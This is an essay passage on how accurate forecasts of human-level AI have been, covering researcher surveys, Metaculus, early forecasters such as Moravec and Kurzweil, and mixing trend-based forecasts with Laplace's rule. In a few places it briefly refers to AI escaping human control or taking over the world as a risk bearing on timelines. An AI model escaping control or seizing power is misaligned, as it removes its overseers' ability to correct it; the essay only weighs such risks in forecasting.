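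### How many separate surprises there were

Most of the benchmark forecasts underestimated progress, but many of them concern the same few developments. Steinhardt's contests and FRI's tournament both included MATH and MMLU, and improvements in language models around 2022 raised scores on both benchmarks. ChatGPT then met five survey milestones at once. The later results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks are all part of the faster trend that began in 2024. These results probably amount to two or three separate surprises. Progress in robotics and games after 2016 was a surprise in the other direction, because it was slower than forecast.

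Grading forecasts before their target date also biases the results toward underestimates of progress. Because the best score on a benchmark can't fall, a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in January of that year, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. FRI's LiveCodeBench Pro result and several of Todd's examples are underestimates found early in this way. They are real, but any overestimates made at the same time can't be confirmed yet. The old list of failed dates for human-level AI has the opposite bias, toward overestimates of progress.

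People are also more likely to write about a forecast that went wrong in an interesting way. AI's continuing failure at Angry Birds gets little attention compared with its progress on famous tests. And companies work hard to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, so those scores may rise faster than ability at tasks nobody measures.

The best evidence comes from contests with questions fixed in advance and all graded once they came due. Forecasters in these contests greatly underestimated benchmark progress in 2021 and 2022, but by 2025 the most bullish group was nearly correct. In forecasts about the economy, people overestimated how soon AI would replace workers but underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

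None of these contests has shown whose date for human-level AI to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected it by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. In FRI's 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks.

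## Whether deep learning ends the old pattern of error

If forecasters always placed human-level AI twenty years away, their predicted date would get one year later every year. The surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016 test this better than the old database of public statements, because people who publish at leading AI conferences answered nearly the same questions in each round. Across these surveys, the expected wait has shrunk by more than half. But a forecast of a shorter wait can still be wrong, so it also matters whether forecasters have better reasons than their predecessors had in 1965.

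### How the horizon has changed since 2016

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, conducted in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, compares the four rounds. The table shows the dates by which respondents, taken together, gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50 percent chance that they could do every occupation.

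| Survey | Every task | Horizon | Every occupation | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | About 2136 | About 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

If the 45-year horizon had held, researchers answering in 2024 would have named 2069. They named 2042, which is 27 years sooner. Eight of those years are due to time passing, and the other 19 to researchers choosing an earlier date.

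The last two forecast horizons for every task fall within the old cluster, but people who always say "about twenty years" would never have said 45 years.

The horizon for the question about occupations, by contrast, grew before it shrank, and at 74 years it is still far outside the cluster. According to Portfolio, the survey's organizers don't know why the two questions produce such different dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reducing the answers to a single median year. Its short summary, which combines the answers about tasks and occupations, gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

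The sample also has limits. The organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses, about one in ten people replied, and 1,580 remained after they removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws from. If those researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, the median for the whole field is earlier than 2042.

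Researchers have become more optimistic since 2012 and 2013, though the dates they give have hardly changed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* surveyed experts in those years and reported even odds of human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, a range that includes the more recent estimate of 2042. But the earlier survey asked about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person, while the 2042 estimate is for a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply, which is much harder.

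AI Impacts' respondents have revised their date for human-level AI three times, and each time they moved it earlier. A forecaster who has already taken in all the evidence can't predict which way the next revision will go. In a year without news, the date should slip a little later, since another year has passed without human-level AI. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would move earlier one time in eight. Progress may have exceeded reasonable expectations each time, particularly after ChatGPT appeared between the second and third surveys. Otherwise, researchers have been slow to react, and today's date is more likely to be too late than too early, which is the opposite of what the old failures suggest.

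Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved further. *Broad timelines* reproduces a chart in which their average estimate of the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five within five years. The estimate has since stopped falling. In late July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, a little over six years away. That question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so it could stay open after machines can do office work well.

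Some individuals have changed their forecasts repeatedly. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99 percent of fully remote workers was 2027. He later pushed it back, and by 2026 his median for AI that matches top experts was 2030. In November 2026 his organization published an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). These forecasts concern different events, but the swings show how much a forecast of a near date can depend on the latest few results.

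The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people revising their forecasts after a report from METR, the evaluation group. He thinks they moved in the right direction but should have done so months earlier, because the AI companies had already described their internal pace. He also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at a little under 50 percent.

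Sceptics' forecasts have also shortened. Ord cites the researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected AGI in ten to twenty years, while people with "long" ones saw no sign of it in the next thirty. Now the short forecasts are for under five years, and many people with long timelines say ten or twenty, which used to count as short. Ord's example of a long forecast comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the automation of all remote work is 2045.

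So forecasters have not simply kept predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away. Mowshowitz goes further and writes that past predictive failures "are not what is important", but this is right only if the causes of those failures have gone away.

### What forecasters have now that they lacked in 1965

Researchers in 1965 could not measure their progress. Good estimated the cost of a thinking machine by counting neurons, but could not check whether a machine with half as many would be half as intelligent. Today's developers know how much computing power and data went into each model, and how errors fell as they used more. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI recently published how the perplexity of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved over time. OpenAI also proposed that other companies publish theirs, so that people could follow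 the pace of progress.

Developers can now track a model's steady improvement by measuring its perplexity. Nothing of this kind was available in 1965, and it gives forecasters some of the feedback they lacked then. But nobody knows what perplexity corresponds to human-level AI, or whether any does, so developers can't tell how much more improvement is needed.

A second difference is that one model can now do many things, including write software, translate and solve competition mathematics, and many people pay to use it. Each early program did only one thing, so to predict human-level AI, Simon had to assume that whatever made these programs work would extend to everything else. Someone who predicts more generality today is extrapolating from generality that already exists. This seems the best reason to expect the early mistakes not to recur, because they depended so heavily on narrow programs.

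Rapid gains on benchmarks are less novel evidence. Newell, Shaw and Simon were also impressed by a run of successes and thought that what remained was a moderate extrapolation from them. Current forecasters have many more data points, and recently they have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. They still have to infer from test scores that a machine could do the work the tests are meant to represent.

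The fourth difference is that AI now does part of the research that improves AI. In 1962 this was the last step in Good's speculation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a working paper from two British research groups, collects evidence that it has begun:

- Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.
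- The company also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.
- The best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they managed tasks of a few seconds.
- One automated system came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference.

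The first two figures come from a company with an interest in them, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. The paper also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. It still argues that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years, and cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long projects by mid-2028.

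Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may speed up only modestly. Suppose AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. The project would take 74 percent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work. A laboratory could gain more by running experiments that it would otherwise have skipped, but the speedup still depends heavily on the tasks that AI can't do. If those tasks are few and easy, progress will be faster than today's trends suggest, but if they include the hardest part of the research, progress will still be limited by how fast people can work.

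Mathematics can test whether AI supplies new ideas as well as labor. In *AI #196* (November 2026), Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which leaves less room for error than an ordinary manuscript. Mowshowitz is a commentator, not a referee, so his report is thin evidence for such a large claim. If the proof holds up, forecasters can no longer assume that only people provide insight.

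### Why the old mistakes could still recur

The most familiar objection is that people mistake success on tests for general competence. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he explains that benchmarks need answers a computer can mark as right or wrong, so their designers end up choosing tidy problems, while much of what people do at work is untidy. He thinks many of the forecasters' predictions have been very accurate, and he does not accuse the forecasters of carelessness, since they built their models before anyone had published data on real use.

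This is close to what Dreyfus said in 1965 about people who extrapolated from logic puzzles to everyday language. The mistake is of the same kind but smaller, because repairing software in a test is much closer to repairing it in an office than a puzzle is to a conversation. Naam can also measure the gap. He reports that it is growing, and if that continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will be too early by a larger margin each year.

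Others point to abilities that machines still lack. In a July 2026 interview (Wiblin 2026), Ord accepted that it was impressive for an AI system to disprove a conjecture of Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics not known to be related. But mathematicians also decide which of infinitely many statements are worth proving, and sometimes create new theories, and Ord has not seen AI do either. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, for example, nobody could have asked how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord thinks progress could be explosive if better AI requires only many small improvements, but if it requires rare ideas like Shannon's, current systems may not speed it up much.

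Ord also thinks that an extremely intelligent machine might lack experience. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but could not yet run Apple. He guesses that such a machine would need between six months and twenty years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, which could close some of this gap faster. The gap delays human-level AI only if the definition includes senior jobs.

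Dreyfus also listed missing abilities, and neural networks have since acquired most of them. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, criticises sceptics for always predicting failure just beyond what machines have already achieved. But researchers have also often thought that some ability was the core of intelligence, built a machine that had it, and found that much was still missing. Neither side can settle the question by pointing to the past. It helps when people name the missing ability in advance, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has done with learning on the job. His median estimate for AI that does this as easily as a person, in any white-collar work, is 2032.

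Ord also differs from Dreyfus in that he can't rule out extremely powerful AI arriving within nine months. Many of today's sceptics are arguing about whether the wait will be three years or fifteen.

A third objection is that developers have improved their models partly by spending far more on each generation, and this can't continue indefinitely. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on its largest system in 2026 and triples the amount every year. It would spend $810 billion in 2030, and by 2035 it would need more than the world economy produces. Doubling every year would only postpone that point to 2040. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build, so growth would probably slow much sooner.

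Nobody could have made this objection in 1965, when Dreyfus doubted that more computing power would help much. People who raise it now accept that more computing power has helped, but question how long anyone can keep paying for it. This is a reason not to extend today's trends far into the future, but human-level AI could still arrive before those trends end.

Many researchers still think that current methods lack something essential. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Of these, 52 percent said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26 percent thought they might be. Yet 66 percent said that AGI already exists or will within five years, so at least 18 percent think both that it requires a breakthrough and that it is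 here or close.

The sample is small and may not be typical, but some respondents expect both that a new idea will be necessary and that it will come quickly, as neural networks did after decades of neglect. Many early forecasters, by contrast, ignored the need for new ideas and waited for faster computers. The respondents may be right, but past breakthroughs are a poor guide to when the next one will come.

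### The forecasts by Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg

Between the failed forecasts of the 1960s and the surveys of the 2010s, a few writers predicted dates for human-level AI that are only now arriving. They mostly extrapolated the price of computing power.

| Forecaster and year | What would happen | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million computer matches the brain's processing power | 2010 | 22 years |
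| Moravec, 1988 | A $1,000 computer does so | 2030 | 42 years |
| Vinge, 1993 | People create superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 years |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | 30 years |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI becomes more likely than not | 2028 | 17 years |

In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, which detects edges and movement before it passes signals to the brain. He worked out that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the same, and judged that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much work, so matching it would take ten trillion calculations a second. He then extended the long decline in the price of a calculation to estimate when a machine of that speed would become affordable.

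Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 20 quadrillion calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by about 2020, and he allowed most of another decade for researchers to work out the software, partly by studying the brain.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 2,000 times Moravec's. If computers double in speed for the same price every year, they cover that factor in 11 years, and if they double every two years, in 22. Huge errors about the brain therefore lead to modest errors in the predicted date when the hardware arrives. But the method doesn't predict when anyone will know how to program that hardware.

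Moravec's hardware forecasts were too cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech spent some $5 million to build a supercomputer with about the speed he had specified, and by 2017 a graphics card that cost about $700 could match it. Both came well ahead of his dates, but neither machine was intelligent. Anyone who had expected human-level AI to come with the hardware in 2010 would have repeated Turing's mistake of 1950. Moravec himself allowed more time and expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, by 2038.

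Kurzweil made nearly the opposite error. In 2020 a graphics card at about the price he specified did some 30 trillion ordinary calculations a second, several hundred times fewer than he had predicted. If a machine still passes his test by 2029, it will be partly because companies trained models on thousands of expensive chips, not because home computers caught up with the brain, so he would deserve more credit for the date than for the method.

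In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote an essay about what would follow superhuman intelligence. He knew that Charles Platt had mocked AI enthusiasts for predicting it for thirty years. To keep his own prediction from shifting as time passed, he gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of 2026, four years of that range will remain.

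Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and has said that Kurzweil's book shaped his thinking, gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. Since he allowed an even chance that it would come after 2028, his forecast would be strongly undermined only if it had still not arrived by 2050.

If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the record of forecasts will no longer be one of constant failure. Early researchers such as Simon predicted it decades too soon, but a later group, including Legg, would have come close with forecasts made up to forty years ahead. People who cite the old failures would then have to explain why today's forecasters resemble Simon more than Legg.

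Even if these four forecasts prove accurate, they will be weaker evidence than four accurate forecasts normally would be. They were not independent, since Vinge cited Moravec and Legg drew on Kurzweil. They are also famous partly because their dates still look plausible. Many others who shared the forecasters' interests also made predictions, and Matthews (2026) points out in *The AI people have been right a lot* that the Extropians, a group of futurists active in the 1990s, have a poor record overall.

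Matthews nonetheless thinks that people who took advanced AI seriously before it existed have earned some trust. As a journalist in 2015, he dismissed them, largely because mainstream computer scientists, insurers and banks seemed unconcerned. He now thinks these groups were either bad at predicting AI or uninterested in it. Changing his mind hurt his pride somewhat, though he now works for an organization that funds work on AI risk. The people he dismissed were right that AI would soon matter a great deal, but that is easier to predict than the year it will reach human level.

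Bolder forecasts can be checked in the same period. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. If it doesn't, his forecast will have failed as plainly as Minsky's did. Ord expects people to declare another forecast a failure sooner, with less justification. Many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction, so if 2027 passes uneventfully, the public may blame authors who had thought a later date more likely.

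### Whether human-level AI is already here

All of this assumes that human-level AI has not arrived, but Chen and colleagues argue that it has. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. They assume that people have general intelligence, and since no person is good at everything, they think it unfair to demand that of a machine.

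Their evidence includes a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, work with leading mathematicians on proofs, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. They also cite a Turing test from March 2025. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reports that judges in that test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time.

In that experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used nearly the same five-minute arrangement that Turing had proposed. They instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality. Judges chose it as the human 73 percent of the time, so they identified the players correctly only 27 percent of the time, below the 70 percent maximum Turing had set.

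This settles Turing's forecast of 1950. He expected such a machine in about fifty years, and it took at most 75, so the wait was at most one and a half times as long as he predicted. His forecast is among the most accurate of the early dated ones. But the test is weaker than he probably imagined. In the same experiment, judges picked ELIZA as the human 23 percent of the time, seven points short of Turing's mark. ELIZA is a program from the 1960s that mostly turns a person's statements into questions.

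The replies to Chen and colleagues mostly question whether human-level intelligence is a single thing that can be detected. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, calls it a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to their question may be yes in one sense and no in another. A philosopher in a discussion at Leiter Reports (2026) was less optimistic than Chen and colleagues, and thought it more useful to ask whether these systems contain consistent models of the world. So far researchers have found evidence both for and against such models.

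Researchers are also divided. In the Cybernews survey, 22 percent said AGI already existed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has hinted that the company's Astra model may mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

Chen and colleagues make a good case that current systems are generally intelligent, but that is different from being able to do nearly all the cognitive work a person can. A machine could have broad knowledge and solve hard problems yet be unable to hold a job for a month because it loses track of long tasks or can't learn from its mistakes. The results from OpenAI and Google suggest this describes current systems fairly well.

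How wrong the old forecasts were depends on how human-level AI is defined. The table scores several of them under three assumptions: human-level AI had arrived by early 2026, as Chen and colleagues argue; it has not arrived by the end of 2026; or it arrives in 2042, when researchers in the latest survey expect machines that can do every task.

| Forecast | Here by 2026 | Not here yet | Arrives in 2042 |
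|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1980 | 46 years too early | At least 46 years too early | 62 years too early |
| Minsky, about 1995 | 31 years too early | At least 31 years too early | 47 years too early |
| Legg's median, 2028 | 2 years too late | Open | 14 years too early |
| Kurzweil, 2029 | 3 years too late | Open | 13 years too early |
| 2012–13 survey, 2040 | 14 years too late | Open | 2 years too early |
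| 2016 survey, 2061 | 35 years too late | Open | 19 years too late |

In the first column, the errors are known and go in both directions. The founders expected human-level AI decades too soon, but everyone in the table who made a forecast after 1990 expected it too late. If that column is right, forecasters don't always predict human-level AI too early. In the middle column, only the old forecasts are known to have failed, because the later dates haven't come yet.

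The table is unfair to some of these forecasters because it applies one arrival date to forecasts about different kinds of machine. The 2016 respondents were asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and no machine could do that in early 2026. Such loose scoring lets optimists and sceptics adjust the definition of human-level AI until the forecasts succeed or fail as they prefer.

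It is fairer to judge each forecast by its own terms. By that standard, the machine Turing predicted arrived late, and the one Simon predicted, which could do any work a man can do, has not arrived. Kurzweil's forecast will be easier to judge than most because his bet with Kapor has written rules.

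## How much probability the record adds to late arrival

A forecaster who can't tell whether the old pattern of error still holds can give each possibility a probability and average the two resulting forecasts using those probabilities as weights. If today's trends are a good guide to when human-level AI will arrive, the forecast of someone who has studied them closely is worth following. If they are no better a guide than the early programs were, the forecast can rest only on the number of years without success.

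### Mixing a forecast with a base rate

Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks can represent the first possibility. *Broad timelines* reported in March 2026 that he gave a 28 percent chance of arrival before the current American presidential term ends in January 2029, 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for all later years, including about 10 percent for the years after 2050. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts his median at December 2030. For the second possibility, Laplace's rule gives an 8 percent chance that human-level AI arrives by January 2033 and a 75 percent chance that it arrives after 2050.

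If the forecaster gives Laplace's rule a weight of 20 percent, the chance of arrival after 2050 is 23 percent (80 percent of Kokotajlo's 10 percent plus 20 percent of Laplace's 75 percent). The same calculation gives a 52 percent chance of arrival by January 2033, so the median falls in late 2032.

The table shows the same calculation with other weights. The medians are based on an even spread of probability between the dates for which Kokotajlo's figures are known.

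| Weight on Laplace's rule | By January 2029 | By January 2033 | After 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 63% | 10% | December 2030 |
| 5% | 27% | 60% | 13% | Spring 2031 |
| 20% | 23% | 52% | 23% | Late 2032 |
| 50% | 15% | 35% | 42% | Early 2040s |
| 100% | 3% | 8% | 75% | 2097 |

Giving Laplace's rule 20 percent of the weight more than doubles the chance of arrival after 2050 but moves the median by less than two years. Kokotajlo puts 13 percent between the end of 2030 and January 2033, so the median needs to move only slightly later to make up for the early probability lost to the base rate. His probability is much more spread out after January 2037, with about 14 percent over 14 years. Once the weight on Laplace's rule passes about 40 percent, the median reaches this later period and quickly becomes later as the weight increases.

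Averaging the two medians instead would be a mistake, because it gives a date that neither forecast favors. Kokotajlo's median is four years from the end of 2026 and Laplace's is 71, so with the same 20 percent weight on Laplace's, the average is about 17 years, or 2044.

The choice of base rate matters less than the weight given to it. Under Davidson's more pessimistic starting estimate, the probability that human-level AI arrives after 2050 is 94 percent instead of 75. With a weight of 20 percent, this raises the mixture's probability only from 23 to 27 percent.

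One problem with the calculation is that Kokotajlo may already have allowed for being wrong. The AI Futures Project describes his figures as "all-things-considered" forecasts, which adjust his model's output. If his trend-based forecast gave no probability to arrival after 2050, he could have reached 10 percent by giving Laplace's rule a weight of about 13 percent. A reader who then gives the rule a further 20 percent weight is giving it 31 percent in total. This is a reason to add less weight to the rule when a forecast already has a long tail than when it comes straight from a model.

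Kokotajlo's forecast has also changed since March. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median earlier by about a year and a half. In August, Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts slightly again and specified that they apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who thinks governments or companies may deliberately slow AI down should therefore add some probability of late arrival. The failed predictions of the 1960s provide no evidence about how likely such a slowdown is.

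### What should set the weight

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong and colleagues give a general reason to mix forecasts this way. Any model depends on assumptions, and if one of them is false, the model is no guide to what will happen, so a forecaster needs something else to fall back on. The weight on the base rate is the probability that the trend-based forecast's assumptions are wrong in a way that makes it useless.

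Evidence should change the weight on Laplace's rule only if it is more likely on one view than on the other. If someone starts with even odds and then sees evidence that is four times as likely when trends are a good guide, the weight on Laplace's rule should fall to 20 percent. For it to fall to 5 percent, the evidence would have to be 19 times as likely.

The failed forecasts are poor evidence for a high weight, because Laplace's rule already counts the years in which they failed. Forecasters' credentials don't help much either. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by all reasonable measures, the Dartmouth organizers' hopes should have been more reliable than the warnings of Dreyfus, an outsider, but the warnings proved more reliable.

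Forecasts that can be checked soon are more useful. Lifland and colleagues now rely mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo thinks these programmers work about twice as fast with AI, and that the gain over their normal speed doubles every five months. He expects that once the speedup reaches about twentyfold, companies would rather lose all their human programmers than lose AI. At that rate, the speedup would be about elevenfold by the end of 2027 and twentyfold around the middle of 2028. If it is only two- or threefold at the end of 2027, the base rate should get more weight.

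This test will work only if someone measures the speedup well. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of fourfold in April 2026, which may be too high. A study by METR found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part.

Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident in his forecast because three methods, based on this speedup, revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods feed into the same model of AI research, and he and his colleagues chose the inputs themselves. They concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

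His past forecasts are better evidence that he isn't repeating the old habit. In November 2020 he gave about a 50 percent chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030, and in January 2026 his median for AI that matches top experts was the end of 2030. These forecasts are for different events, and between them he moved his date to 2027 and then back. But a forecaster who always said "ten years" would have moved from 2030 to 2036 over the same period.

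A weight of 5 percent looks too low, since it implies near certainty that current trends lead to human-level AI, and AI still does much better on tests than at real work. A weight of 50 percent seems too high, because it ignores the evidence from one kind of model spreading across so many tasks. Forecasters who build models tend to make adjustments nearer the lower end. Brendan Halstead, one of Lifland's co-authors, had a model that put the chance that companies would rather lose their programmers than lose AI at 70 percent by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and used 60 and 80 percent instead. Giving Laplace's rule a weight of 10 to 15 percent would have had about the same effect, though the rule counts years without human-level AI, which is harder to build than the AI in Halstead's forecast.

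The weight should also change as years pass. Kokotajlo gave a 24 percent chance that AI that matches top experts would not arrive by January 2037, while Laplace's rule gave 88 percent. If it has not arrived by then, a forecaster who started with a 20 percent weight on Laplace's rule should have raised it to about 48 percent.

### Discounting forecasts, or just widening them

Muehlhauser found that people exaggerate the early hype about AI. This weakens the case for moving the whole forecast later. That case depends on a view he encountered, that past hype makes today's forecasts too optimistic.

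Eli Lifland once applied a similar discount. According to the AI Futures Project, his median in 2021 was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people who work on AI and its risks are biased or selected towards expecting early arrival. In July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, he moved his median to about 2050 but kept a "fat right tail". By January 2026 his median was the start of 2035. Nobody knows yet which of these dates is closest. But his 2022 forecast, which treated late dates as a possibility to allow for rather than as the central estimate, was easier to reconcile with rapid progress.

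Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from the collected forecasts. This is a good reason not to treat the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year cluster as grounds for adding twenty years to every forecast, but it isn't an objection to Laplace's rule, which doesn't use those forecasts.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) ends by calling for a larger change, "dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline prediction". Grace found a spreadsheet error that invalidated part of its case. Its remaining arguments, that experts get little feedback and disagree by decades, would be reasons for a wide range even if no old forecast had failed.

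In *How We're Predicting AI*, a conference talk on the same research, Armstrong (2012) added another argument for a wide range. The best forecasts he knew of were for whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in thin slices and running a model of it on a computer. The forecasters had divided the work into steps and explained why it needed no new insight. Even so, when his colleague Anders Sandberg simulated how long it might take under three scenarios, the results spanned the whole century. Armstrong inferred that most other forecasts should be at least as uncertain. This was reasonable in 2012, but forecasters today can measure AI progress in ways that nobody could then, so their forecasts can reasonably be less uncertain than Sandberg's results.

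### Ord's case for broad timelines

*Broad timelines* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on failed predictions. Ord first argues that too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. If two equally informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be nearer the truth about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

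Ord's second argument is that most of these experts have wide distributions. He reproduces forecasts from 2023 by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks combining the three would be a reasonable approach. In Epoch AI's summary of leading estimates from the same year, every 80 percent interval was at least fifty years wide.

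Ord's median date for transformative AI, by which he means AI powerful enough to take over the world, is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. A quite different argument supports an interval nearly as wide. Someone who followed Kokotajlo and gave Laplace's rule a 20 percent weight would get an interval that starts around 2027 and ends no earlier than 2097, with a median about six years earlier than Ord's.

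Disagreement among today's forecasters can by itself justify a substantial probability of late arrival. Erdil's median for the automation of all remote work is 2045, so he gives it less than a 50 percent chance of coming after 2050. Someone who trusted him and Kokotajlo equally would give it up to a 30 percent chance of coming after 2050, about the same as someone who gave Laplace's rule a weight of 30 percent. They could reach that figure without deciding whether today's forecasters resemble Simon and Good, which is the weakest step in the argument from past failures.

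But Ord's approach depends on which experts a forecaster takes seriously. In 1967, someone who combined only Simon's, Good's and Minsky's dates would have got a range from 1980 to about 2000, and all three were wrong. Including researchers like those who answered Michie's poll, 42 percent of whom expected to wait more than fifty years, would have made the range much wider. Today's experts could also all be wrong in the same direction, because they read the same results and talk to one another. The record is most useful as a reason to assign some probability to dates later than any of them favor.

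Ord warns against using a wide distribution as an excuse to choose a convenient date. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting within a year and decides to act as if it won't. In the mixture with a 20 percent weight, arrival before January 2029 and arrival after 2050 each have a 23 percent chance, so a planner has no good reason to prepare for only one of them.

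### Why early arrival may still deserve more attention

Early and late arrival may deserve different amounts of effort even if they are equally likely. People who favor work on early arrival say that fewer others will have prepared for it, that AI is more likely to escape human control if it comes soon, and that such work usually remains useful if AI comes later. If an hour spent on early arrival does three times as much good as an hour spent on late arrival, early arrival deserves priority when the two are equally likely. The added probability of late arrival hardly weakens this case, since the 20 percent weight lowers the chance of arrival by January 2029 only from 28 to 23 percent.

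Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, distinguishes between how likely a date is and how much good someone could do if AI arrived then. It accepts that neglect and the risk of a takeover are important, but argues that people who cite them overlook major considerations on the other side. One, which Ord describes, is that some projects grow for years and so do far more good if AI comes late. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to help others, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members.

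Ord agrees that governments should do more to prepare for early arrival. He is less sure that people who already work on AI risk should do more, because he thinks they may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started betting on it.

Another reply is that past errors are a reason to widen both sides of a forecast. After Armstrong's talk, someone asked him whether more uncertainty meant expecting AI later than people commonly thought. He answered that the uncertainty should grow "in both directions", because a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow. His own 80 percent interval for AI's arrival was about 5 to 100 years.

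Armstrong is right that bad forecasting alone doesn't imply that human-level AI will arrive late. The effect depends on the forecaster's starting estimate. Kokotajlo already gave a 10 percent chance of arrival within about a year, so widening his forecast would mostly add probability to later dates. Someone who is sure that human-level AI is fifty years away could add probability to both earlier and later dates. Even Laplace's rule gives about a 5 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2030, so giving the rule some weight would raise the early probability for anyone who starts below that.

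### Whether to start a five-year book

Ord's example of a slow project is a book that needs five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving first, which reduces the book's expected value by 20 percent. The book is therefore the better choice only if, before that reduction, it is at least 1.25 times as valuable as the best project that has its effect right away.

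The table shows how this changes for a book started at the end of 2026. The figures based on Kokotajlo's forecast are approximate.

| Forecast | AI arrives first | Value the book keeps | How much better the book must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 57% | 43% | 2.3 times |
| Kokotajlo with 20% Laplace | 47% | 53% | 1.9 times |
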